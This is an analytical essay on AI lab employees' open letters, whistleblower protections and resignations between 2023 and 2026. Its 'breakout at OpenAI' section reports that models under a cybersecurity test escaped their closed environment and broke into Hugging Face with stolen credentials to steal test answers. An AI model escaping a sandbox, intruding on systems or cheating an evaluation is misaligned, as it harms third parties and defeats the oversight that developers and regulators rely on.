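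The reported totals also vary. The Future of Life Institute gave 27,565 signatures on 5 May 2023, and its live page had reached 31,810 by August 2026. Other writers put the figure above 50,000 within two months of publication, perhaps because they included unverified names. Only the names from the labs matter for employee pressure, and there were so few that a single false entry could change the result for a whole company.

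### Why so few insiders signed

Hardly anyone inside the labs explained publicly why they had not signed the letter. Sam Altman did, saying it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune (2023). Margaret Mitchell, who used to oversee ethical AI research at Google, criticised it on similar grounds, telling Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Her complaint was fair because the letter set no threshold, though the institute suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a measure.

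Mitchell objected to the letter, which cited a well-known paper she had co-written. Other critics accused the institute of worrying about imaginary apocalypses while neglecting racist and sexist bias in existing systems. Employees who disliked what their company was doing to people in 2023 did not necessarily want to sign a letter about losing control of civilisation.

Outsiders guessed that company lawyers had told staff not to sign, that executives feared investors' reaction, or that an agreement between competitors to hold back their products might break antitrust law. The last guess is plausible. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned antitrust as one of the obstacles to a slowdown when he signed the 2026 statement.

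An OpenAI researcher who signed in 2023 would also have been publicly asking their own employer to stop work on its next model, with almost no colleagues signing too. Most people would find that hard even if they fully agreed.

### What the signers expected

In the spring of 2023, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked some of the early signers why they had signed (Struckman and Kupiec, *Why They're Worried*, 2023). They sent 143 emails to the first 100 signers with public addresses and nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people.

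Almost none of them expected a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he didn't believe anybody who signed would "actually expect" one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted developers, regulators or the public to take notice.

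Several felt some sympathy for the labs. Phillip Isola, an MIT professor who had spent a year as a visiting researcher at OpenAI, blamed competition and "incentives toward power". Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan thought the companies did not want to destroy the world but did not trust one another to stop. Peter Reiner, a professor at the University of British Columbia, hoped the letter would give cautious companies "some cover". Perilli doubted that anyone with a chance to build the first artificial general intelligence would let a group of researchers get in the way.

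Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a university course and admit that the sample is very small and biased. They interviewed only signers, most of them academics, so their results are weak evidence about the few lab employees on the list. The interviews do show that a long list of signatures can hide wide disagreement about what the signers want, a weakness the 2026 statement shared.

No leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May 2023 that it was already training Gemini, and in July Elon Musk, the letter's most famous signer, launched xAI to compete with OpenAI. The Decoder later judged that the letter had not changed the industry's pace. Reiner thought it had probably slowed the labs a little, but conceded that nobody could know how fast they would have moved without it.

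At the end of May, Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, did sign a different statement. This one-sentence statement from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Unlike the earlier call to slow AI, it required no action from them.

### A breakout at OpenAI

By the summer of 2026 the labs themselves were talking about slowing down. On 4 June, Axios reported, Anthropic became the first lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, Altman and Jakub Pachocki,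 OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international organisation the following week that could slow frontier development when necessary.

Then, on 21 July, OpenAI revealed a serious security incident. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, were taking a cybersecurity test inside a closed environment when they found a previously unknown flaw that let them onto the open internet. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in order to steal the answers to the test.

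Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion, and reported it to the police, days before OpenAI connected it with its own models. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause model training. So a single lab can stop for a while, despite competition with other labs, when it is alarmed enough by what its own models have done. But a short halt to fix its own security sets a lab back much less than an open-ended one, and may prevent something worse from happening to it.

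### What 1,300 employees asked for

A week later, on 28 July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...". Its signers wrote that leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world had no means of slowing them all together.

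They did not ask any lab to slow down now. They set no deadline and did not threaten to resign, strike or refuse any task. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the option of one.

The count was 1,134 at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison (2026). A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved the list on the first day, when 267 of the signers were anonymous. The main employers that day were as follows:

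| Employer | Signers at launch | Estimated share of staff | Senior signers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 9.8% | Chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann |
| OpenAI | 330 | 3.3% | Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen |
| Google | 191 | 1.9% | DeepMind's strategy chief, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety, Anca Dragan |
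| Meta | 62 | No estimate | Chief scientist Shengjia Zhao |

Andrew Trask, whom the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, calculated the percentages. They are rough estimates, based on slightly later counts of signers and staff numbers from LinkedIn. The Google percentage compares signers from anywhere in Google with a workforce of about 10,000, apparently DeepMind's. The signers would make up about 0.1% of all Google staff, far below the 5–6% who signed the Maven letter.

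Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI and founded Safe Superintelligence, also signed, as did John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines. thezvi noted that the staff of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, were conspicuously absent.

Anthropic said it supported the petition. OpenAI said that at some point AI might accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace" it, and that it hoped to help the government develop the tools to do so. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that he credited OpenAI's researchers rather than the company. The difference matters, but Altman's remarks leave it unclear whether researchers drafted a statement in their spare time or the company edited a petition addressed to its regulator.

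### Why the numbers grew so much

The 2026 request was easier to support than the 2023 request for the labs to stop within days. The 2026 signers wanted a government to begin preparing for a slowdown that might never be necessary. According to thezvi, this and the choice of "pace" over "pause" allowed people with very different views of the danger to sign.

They expressed different views in the comments they published alongside their names. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that, to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Another OpenAI employee was proud to sign but did not favour stopping. Dean Ball, who leads the company's work on "strategic futures", did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

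Fear was also a motive, and the Hugging Face incident had given people a new reason for it. A DeepMind safety researcher wrote that tests could show whether an AI system behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. Penington said he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and now rather wished they were harder to find.

Signing was also easier because the bosses had signed. Nearly half of the signatures came from Anthropic, where employees who signed were agreeing with their chief executive. They risked almost nothing by signing, so the 1,300 names don't show how many people would refuse work. The names are better evidence of what lab employees believe, because nobody had to sign and because hundreds of people at competing companies rarely warn that their own industry could slip out of control.

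Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had signed the 2023 letter, was glad that the statement existed but found it far too soft. He objected especially to its opening promise of "a dramatically better future". He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin by praising the better commutes it might bring. thezvi agreed with much of this but thought that blunter wording would have lost too many signers. It probably would have lost some, but whether a longer list was worth the vaguer text depends on whom the statement was meant to persuade. A politician who doesn't know the background could easily read it as a request for better cybersecurity.

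### Is there a line from Maven?

For the 2023 letter there is a little evidence of Maven's influence, and it is weak.

- **Citations.** When the Future of Life Institute looked for a precedent, it chose the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA. The letter also mentions limits on human cloning, but not Maven.
- **People.** Peter Asaro, who co-wrote the academics' letter supporting Google's employees in May 2018, signed the pause letter. Bengio signed the academics' letter and advised on this one. But neither of them worked at Google, and both had campaigned on the dangers of AI for other reasons.
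- **Methods.** An open letter with famous signatures is not distinctive, and the institute was already using such appeals in 2018.

The link to "Pacing the Frontier" is weaker still. The statement does not mention Maven, and no organiser or signer is known to have cited the 2018 protests as a model. Their comparisons come from nuclear history. Gao wrote of a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", an Anthropic employee wrote of splitting the atom, and another OpenAI researcher wrote of the Manhattan Project. Some of the anonymous signers may have joined the Maven protests, but nobody can check this because those signers were never publicly listed either.

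The statement seems to come from the movement concerned with catastrophic risks from AI rather than from the one against military contracts. The Decoder names two nonprofits that helped with the statement, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had published a letter on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute in October 2023. Carroll's name also appears on the pause letter of 2023, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. The statement's methods most resemble those of "We Will Not Be Divided", which had brought together employees of rival companies five months earlier and also let them sign anonymously.

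In 2026, Maven came up often in discussions of military work. Fortune used it to explain why Google's staff had less power over the new Pentagon contract. The AI newsletter Obsolete cited it in arguing that protests and open letters no longer work as they once did. But journalists who wrote about the pacing statement had little reason to mention a dispute in which employees opposed their executives.

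### Lobbying, or the only way to stop a race?

The obvious criticism of "Pacing the Frontier" is that it was lobbying by the labs with their employees' names attached. Anthropic and OpenAI had already called for something similar in June. Their executives signed the text, the companies endorsed it, and OpenAI helped write it. None of them had to change what they were doing. Axios noted that Altman was trying to please both sides that week, since OpenAI also backed investment in open AI technology.

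One reader of thezvi's post argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on managers, as the letter from OpenAI's staff did in November 2023. This letter was meant to change government policy, and the reader expected it to fail, much as physicists' letters against nuclear weapons had. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, disagreed, writing that officials know they don't understand the subject, so a credible public signal helps them justify acting.

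The table at the start of this section provides the reply to the charge. If no lab can safely slow down alone, employees who force their own managers to stop may hand the lead to a less careful competitor. Only a government, or several together, can penalise every lab that races. On this view, the executives' signatures are useful because they suggest that the labs would accept a common limit. Schulman wrote that he had signed partly because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary.

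This is a good reason to address the government, but it doesn't justify asking nothing of the labs. Schulman wanted the labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted companies to be more open about training runs and how they use new models internally. A lab could do a fair amount of this without falling far behind, and 1,300 employees could have asked for it by a particular date. They would probably have lost some executives' signatures, but they would have learned something about how sincere the remaining executives were.

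The US government was already controlling the release of models when the statement appeared. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which is the danger the signers described. An agreement to slow that work would also need China's participation and would frighten investors. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market's value was tied to AI.

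The labs' leaders have since become more specific. In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. In November Amodei proposed a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor, though he still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would write the rules to suit themselves. The criticism has some merit, since a large company can afford assessments and testing more easily than a small one. But the compulsory wait would fall mainly on the few companies able to train such a model, including Anthropic.

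## The 2024 right-to-warn letter and legal protection for insiders

A limit on AI development works only if somebody can tell when a company breaks it, and the company's own staff are usually the first to know. Google's employees could protest against Maven once they learned of it, and after the leak anyone could judge whether Google should help label drone footage. The dangers of an unreleased AI model are much harder to judge from outside, because the lab controls the test results and internal warnings.

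In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's safety board had approved the model. Microsoft at first denied this. It changed its account after a former OpenAI employee spoke up and reporters pursued the story, according to a letter to Sam Altman from Senator Warren's office (2024). Until then, nobody outside the two companies could have objected.

In 2024 a small group of lab employees, who were not refusing any work, asked for the freedom to tell outsiders what they knew. The Maven signers had not asked for this.

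### Equity in exchange for silence

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids current or former employees to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and even admitting that it existed was a breach, as Vox's Kelsey Piper wrote in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

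OpenAI enforced the agreement through pay. Much of its employees' wealth was in company equity, which vested, or became theirs, as they worked there. Under the exit terms, people who criticised OpenAI could lose vested equity, so they risked losing pay for past work as well as the future salary anyone gives up by resigning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

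Because of the secrecy, outsiders also couldn't tell whether a former employee who said nothing about OpenAI's safety work was satisfied or had promised to keep quiet.

Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that he and other senior executives had signed leaked documents containing such terms. This doesn't prove that he knew, since a chief executive may sign papers without reading them closely. Even if OpenAI never carried out the threat, someone with $2 million at stake has good reason to keep quiet.

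OpenAI gave way within about a week. On 23 May it released most former employees from the agreements and told them that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). By the end of July it had told senators that it had voided the clauses for all current and former employees. OpenAI lost very little by conceding, and keeping the clauses would have hurt its standing with the researchers it wanted to hire.

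In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief criticising the company in Elon Musk's lawsuit against it. According to Fortune (2025), one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of OpenAI's practices. Markov was by then working for Anthropic, a competitor.

### Thirteen signatures

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's retreat, 13 current and former lab employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind:

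| | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Working at OpenAI | 0 | 4 |
| Formerly at OpenAI | 5 | 2 |
| Working at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |
| Formerly at Google DeepMind | 1 | 0 |

Neel Nanda of DeepMind, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee of an AI company to sign the letter by name. Nobody then working at OpenAI did so. The eminent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

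The signers argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems, have only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the labs properly, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. But confidentiality agreements stopped employees from speaking to anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". They asked every advanced AI company to accept four principles:

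1. **No gagging over risk.** The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
2. **An anonymous channel.** Current and former employees will be able to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, through a process whose anonymity they can verify.
3. **Open criticism.** Employees may also raise concerns with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
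4. **Protection as a last resort.** The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter's fourth principle goes much further than the others, because it would let an employee break an ordinary duty of confidentiality. The signers accepted that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, employees should try it first.

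There is almost no evidence that the Maven protest influenced the letter. The letter doesn't mention it, and although the signers write that they are "not the first" to speak about these issues, that could refer to almost anyone. None of the seven named signers is known to have taken part in the Maven campaign, and nobody can check the six anonymous ones. Bengio supported both, but from outside the companies. The Maven organisers collected thousands of names inside one company to stop one project, whereas the letter's 13 signers relied on what they knew and asked for a rule covering all the labs. The letter came more directly out of the movement concerned with catastrophic risk. Ramana Kumar, the former DeepMind signer, had also signed the 2023 pause letter.

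### Secrets, leaks and false alarms

A company has reason to resist these principles, because its training methods may be worth billions and a departing researcher could hand them to a competitor while claiming to warn the public. The third principle addresses this concern by excluding trade secrets, but a convincing warning may depend on confidential evidence. A company can easily deny a statement that "the safety tests were inadequate" unless the employee can produce the results.

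Publication can also be dangerous. An employee who explains how a model escaped its test environment may help someone else repeat the escape. The signers proposed sending such details first to a regulator or an independent body, and not releasing confidential information unnecessarily. This is sensible, but they didn't say who decides whether a channel is adequate or has failed. The company will probably say that its hotline works, and an employee who has waited months for a reply will disagree.

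A warning may be weak because the employee sees only part of a project or resents a manager. The letter sets no standard of evidence for warnings. An expert body could investigate a mistaken report and close it without publicity, which is another reason to prefer such a body to the press.

Leaks can also give managers an excuse to tell staff less, as Liz Fong-Jones warned during the Maven dispute. The letter does not directly address this problem, although employees who trust a private channel have less reason to leak.

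These objections count mainly against the fourth principle. They don't justify threatening to take away someone's vested pay for criticising the company, or denying employees a confidential way to reach a regulator.

### Which principles have the labs adopted?

OpenAI said in response to the letter that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. Neither company accepted the four principles as a set, and no leading lab is known to have done so since.

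OpenAI had already largely met the letter's first demand by releasing former staff from their non-disparagement terms, so that change can't be credited to the letter. Anthropic promised in its October 2024 safety policy not to use such terms to stop people from raising safety concerns. Google took more than two years to say that it would ease DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism for new hires.

On the letter's second principle, OpenAI told senators in July 2024 that it had set up an anonymous "Integrity Line" that March, before the letter was published. Senator Warren's office asked how many reports the line had received, how many had reached the board and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. These were good questions, because a company-run hotline is not the independent route the signers wanted.

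The third principle is mostly about culture, which outsiders can't easily check. OpenAI said its employee handbook now forbade retaliation and told staff they could report to any government agency, but this did not give them a right to speak to the public. No lab is known to have accepted the fourth principle.

### A danger that breaks no law

The signers also complained that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because such laws "focus on illegal activity". Suppose, for example, that an engineer in California tests whether AI models can break into computers. She finds that the supposedly closed test environment has a poorly secured connection to the internet, and she thinks the next model may be able to exploit it. Her manager decides to run the test anyway, because fixing the connection would delay a release. She warns a state official, and the company fires her.

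Under California's general whistleblower law, she has to show that she had reasonable cause to believe she was reporting a violation of the law, which she can't do if no law sets a standard for sealing off such a test. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of specific dangers as well as crimes, but it protects only government employees. If she had waited until the model escaped and broke into another company, she could have reported a computer crime and had better legal protection, but her warning would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

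Sayidali and colleagues discuss a similar case based on the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They conclude it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who warned the government beforehand.

### What California's law added

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, was partly meant to close this gap. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and places extra duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law gives employees two main ways to report a concern.

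Any employee can report a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and bars them from making materially misleading statements about it. If the engineer's employer had promised in its framework to seal off dangerous tests and failed to, she could report it. But companies write their own frameworks, and a company worried about such reports has a reason to keep its promises vague, because employees can hold it to precise ones.

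A "covered employee" can also report a danger that breaks no law. The term means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer probably qualifies, but LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only a small safety team, and the courts may have to decide which.

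She would then have to show that the danger came from a "catastrophic risk". For SB 53 this means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight
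- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A model escaping from an employee's test fits the list, but she might struggle to predict that it would cause a billion dollars of damage. LawAI worries that people will stay silent because they can't estimate the damage. It also objects that the threshold excludes a danger to 49 people, while New York's whistleblower law covers serious harm to one person.

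SB 53 would give little protection to employees in a new Maven protest, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A Google engineer who feared what the Pentagon might lawfully do with Gemini could not rely on the law to report that concern.

SB 53 also does not protect contractors, whom labs often rely on to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier version did, according to a California State Assembly analysis. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards.

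The remedies are better than the definitions. An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden on the company matters because employers rarely admit to retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and whichever side has to prove its case in such a dispute is at a serious disadvantage.

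The state's own penalty is much weaker. California can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. LawAI also points out that the state's attorney general has no clear mandate to act on a report if the company has broken no law. The engineer's report might therefore not stop the test, even if she keeps her job.

### The federal bill and the European rules

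The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect insiders more simply. Employees could report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and Grassley's office cited AI companies' alleged use of restrictive exit agreements as a reason. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

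The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects only reports of illegal conduct, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an engineer in Paris could argue that running a leaky test was itself a breach. The directive also protects whistleblowers' relatives. LawAI would like the same protection in California, where both members of a couple often work in AI. An engineer in San Francisco would gain little from the directive, because a European court can't easily give her back a job in California.

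DeepMind's London staff come under British law instead. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 already covers reports of dangers to anyone's health or safety, even if those dangers are legal, and voids any contract term that forbids a protected report.

| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** | Employees; only "covered" ones for catastrophic risks | Breaches of law; catastrophic risks | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | Lawsuit, legal fees, court order against retaliation |
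| **Federal bill, not yet law in August 2026** | Employees; contractors too in the defence-bill version | Substantial and specific dangers; breaches of law | Congress, the Justice Department, managers | Reinstatement and double back pay |
| **European Union** | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company, national authorities, the EU's AI Office; the public in some cases | Ban on retaliation, compensation under national law |
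| **Britain** | Employees and many other workers | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health or safety | The employer or listed regulators; others under stricter conditions | Compensation from an employment tribunal |

The European rules come closest to the letter's fourth principle. In the EU, someone who has reported a breach to the authorities and seen no proper action within a set time, usually three months, can make it public. They can do so immediately if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent. SB 53 gives no right to go public in either case.

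### Reports so far

The best-known report by AI employees concerned exit agreements. In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. They alleged that the company's contracts required staff to get its consent before giving federal authorities confidential information, and to give up the rewards that Congress offers to whistleblowers. They could use an existing channel because, unusually, they could name a law they thought the company had broken. No resulting penalty is publicly known.

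No employee is publicly known to have used SB 53, but that is weak evidence that none has, because California exempts employees' reports from its public records law and the attorney general's first yearly summary isn't due until January 2027. An early public accusation under SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group, which alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model; OpenAI disputed the allegation (Nolan, 2026).

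In September New York's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through an anonymous portal, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). From January 2027 she can also sue large developers that break the state's new AI safety law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) sets out his allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Employees would be well placed to show what OpenAI knew, but there is no public information on whether any helped bring the case.

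## Whether resigning or staying restrains a lab more

Whistleblower laws can help an employee who reports a danger and wants to keep her job. Some people at frontier labs have a more basic worry about whether they should be doing the job at all. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right but stayed at the company. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

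### Two arguments, premise by premise

The argument for leaving goes like this:

1. The lab loses skill that it can't quickly replace.
2. The person can now say in public what an employee can't.
3. Managers who have seen people leave will believe the next person who threatens to.
4. So each resignation makes it harder for the lab to carry on as before.

And the argument for staying:

1. People inside learn of plans early, and can argue against them while there is still time to change them.
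2. If worried people leave, less worried people will replace them, and fewer colleagues will object to the next decision.
3. So the lab is more careful with the worried people than without them.

Whether losing an employee's skills restrains the lab depends on the employee's job. The next model may come later if someone who trains new models leaves, but if a safety researcher leaves, the lab may build the same model on the same date with less checking.

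The argument for staying assumes that managers sometimes listen. It also ignores that a researcher who stays to make a lab more careful may spend most of the week making its models more capable. Staying restrains the lab only if the researcher's influence outweighs that work.

### The group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several senior colleagues left around the same time. They wanted to build powerful AI with more attention to safety, under leaders they trusted, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. OpenAI carried on without them and released ChatGPT in November 2022.

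At first the departures may have led to a little restraint. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid setting off a race. It released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had started one, and became one of OpenAI's strongest competitors. After he resigned, Coxon wrote that Anthropic had "largely initiated" the race to build AI that improves itself. He thought OpenAI had to drop side projects such as Sora, its video generator, to keep up, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

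Coxon had just quit in despair, and Google and others would have competed with OpenAI anyway, but another well-funded lab almost certainly added to the pressure. Leaving gave the founders the power to refuse a customer, which they would not have had as OpenAI employees and which they used against the Pentagon in 2026. But it probably also sped up the technology they were worried about.

### Hinton leaves Google

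Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023, aged 75. He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how his words would affect the company. He said Google had acted responsibly, and he wasn't asking it to change anything.

Google lost little capacity when Hinton left, because he worked there part-time, and there is no sign that his departure delayed anything. But he could now speak freely, and people listened. He signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, endorsed the right-to-warn letter a year later, and in 2025 criticised Google for changing its position on military AI. He is the best example of this benefit of resigning, although few people who resign have his reputation.

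### Two departures from OpenAI in 2024

Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company set up in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024, writing that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted OpenAI to put far more effort into safety.

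Instead, OpenAI dissolved the team. On 28 May it announced a new safety committee and said that it had begun training its next frontier model. Leike joined Anthropic the same day. His departure fits the warning that resignations leave behind a workforce less inclined to object, especially as Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, resigned the same week he did. But by Leike's account the team had been losing arguments with managers while he was there, so staying longer might not have achieved much.

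Daniel Kokotajlo had left OpenAI the month before because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. His departure didn't slow down any model either, but it helped end OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements, which made it safer for employees who left later to speak out. Ending the agreements was a specific change that required almost no sacrifice from the company, whereas Leike had wanted it to reorder its priorities.

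Kokotajlo also kept writing, and in 2025 he and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill everyone. In September 2026 Coxon, who had also left a lab, recommended it to his readers and said it was "on track so far".

### The resignations of 2026

In February Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He did not specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Such a letter may move colleagues, but it doesn't give managers a specific demand to concede.

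Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first". He wanted slower development and more openness from the labs. He disagreed with Anthropic's leaders over whether the United States and China could ever negotiate a way out of the race.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Within about a week, the lab chief executives called for a slowdown, adding to a surge of public attention that Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, date from Coxon's post. Sam Altman and Elon Musk also accepted Amodei's proposal to place independent monitors inside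 the labs.

The timing suggests that Coxon's resignation helped, but it was hardly the only cause. "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July, and models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into real computer systems that summer. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast.

No lab is known to have delayed a model because Coxon left. OpenAI's and Anthropic's training pauses in 2026 followed incidents involving their own models. The week Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

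The reaction inside Anthropic complicates both arguments. Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, posted a long thread in support. Evidently some employees can speak bluntly without leaving, though far fewer people would have noticed them if Coxon had not resigned first.

But Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. If so, the most influential people at these labs are already worried, and the labs are racing anyway. Anthropic, whose staff seem more worried than most, has dropped its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). This counts against the idea that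 keeping worried people inside a lab is enough to restrain it.

### Hassabis's seat at the table

Demis Hassabis, who advised researchers in 2019 to vote with their feet, has become a prominent defender of staying. While he and DeepMind's other founders were negotiating with Google for more independence, they made a plan to leave using $5 billion of outside capital, including $1 billion from the investor Reid Hoffman. Google rejected the independent structure they wanted, but they stayed.

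Hassabis concluded that formal governance doesn't make AI safe. He thought that independent boards pursue their own agendas, that safety charters draw lines in the wrong places, and that a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch". He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in their decisions. OpenAI's experience partly supports this view, since its board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out for a week.

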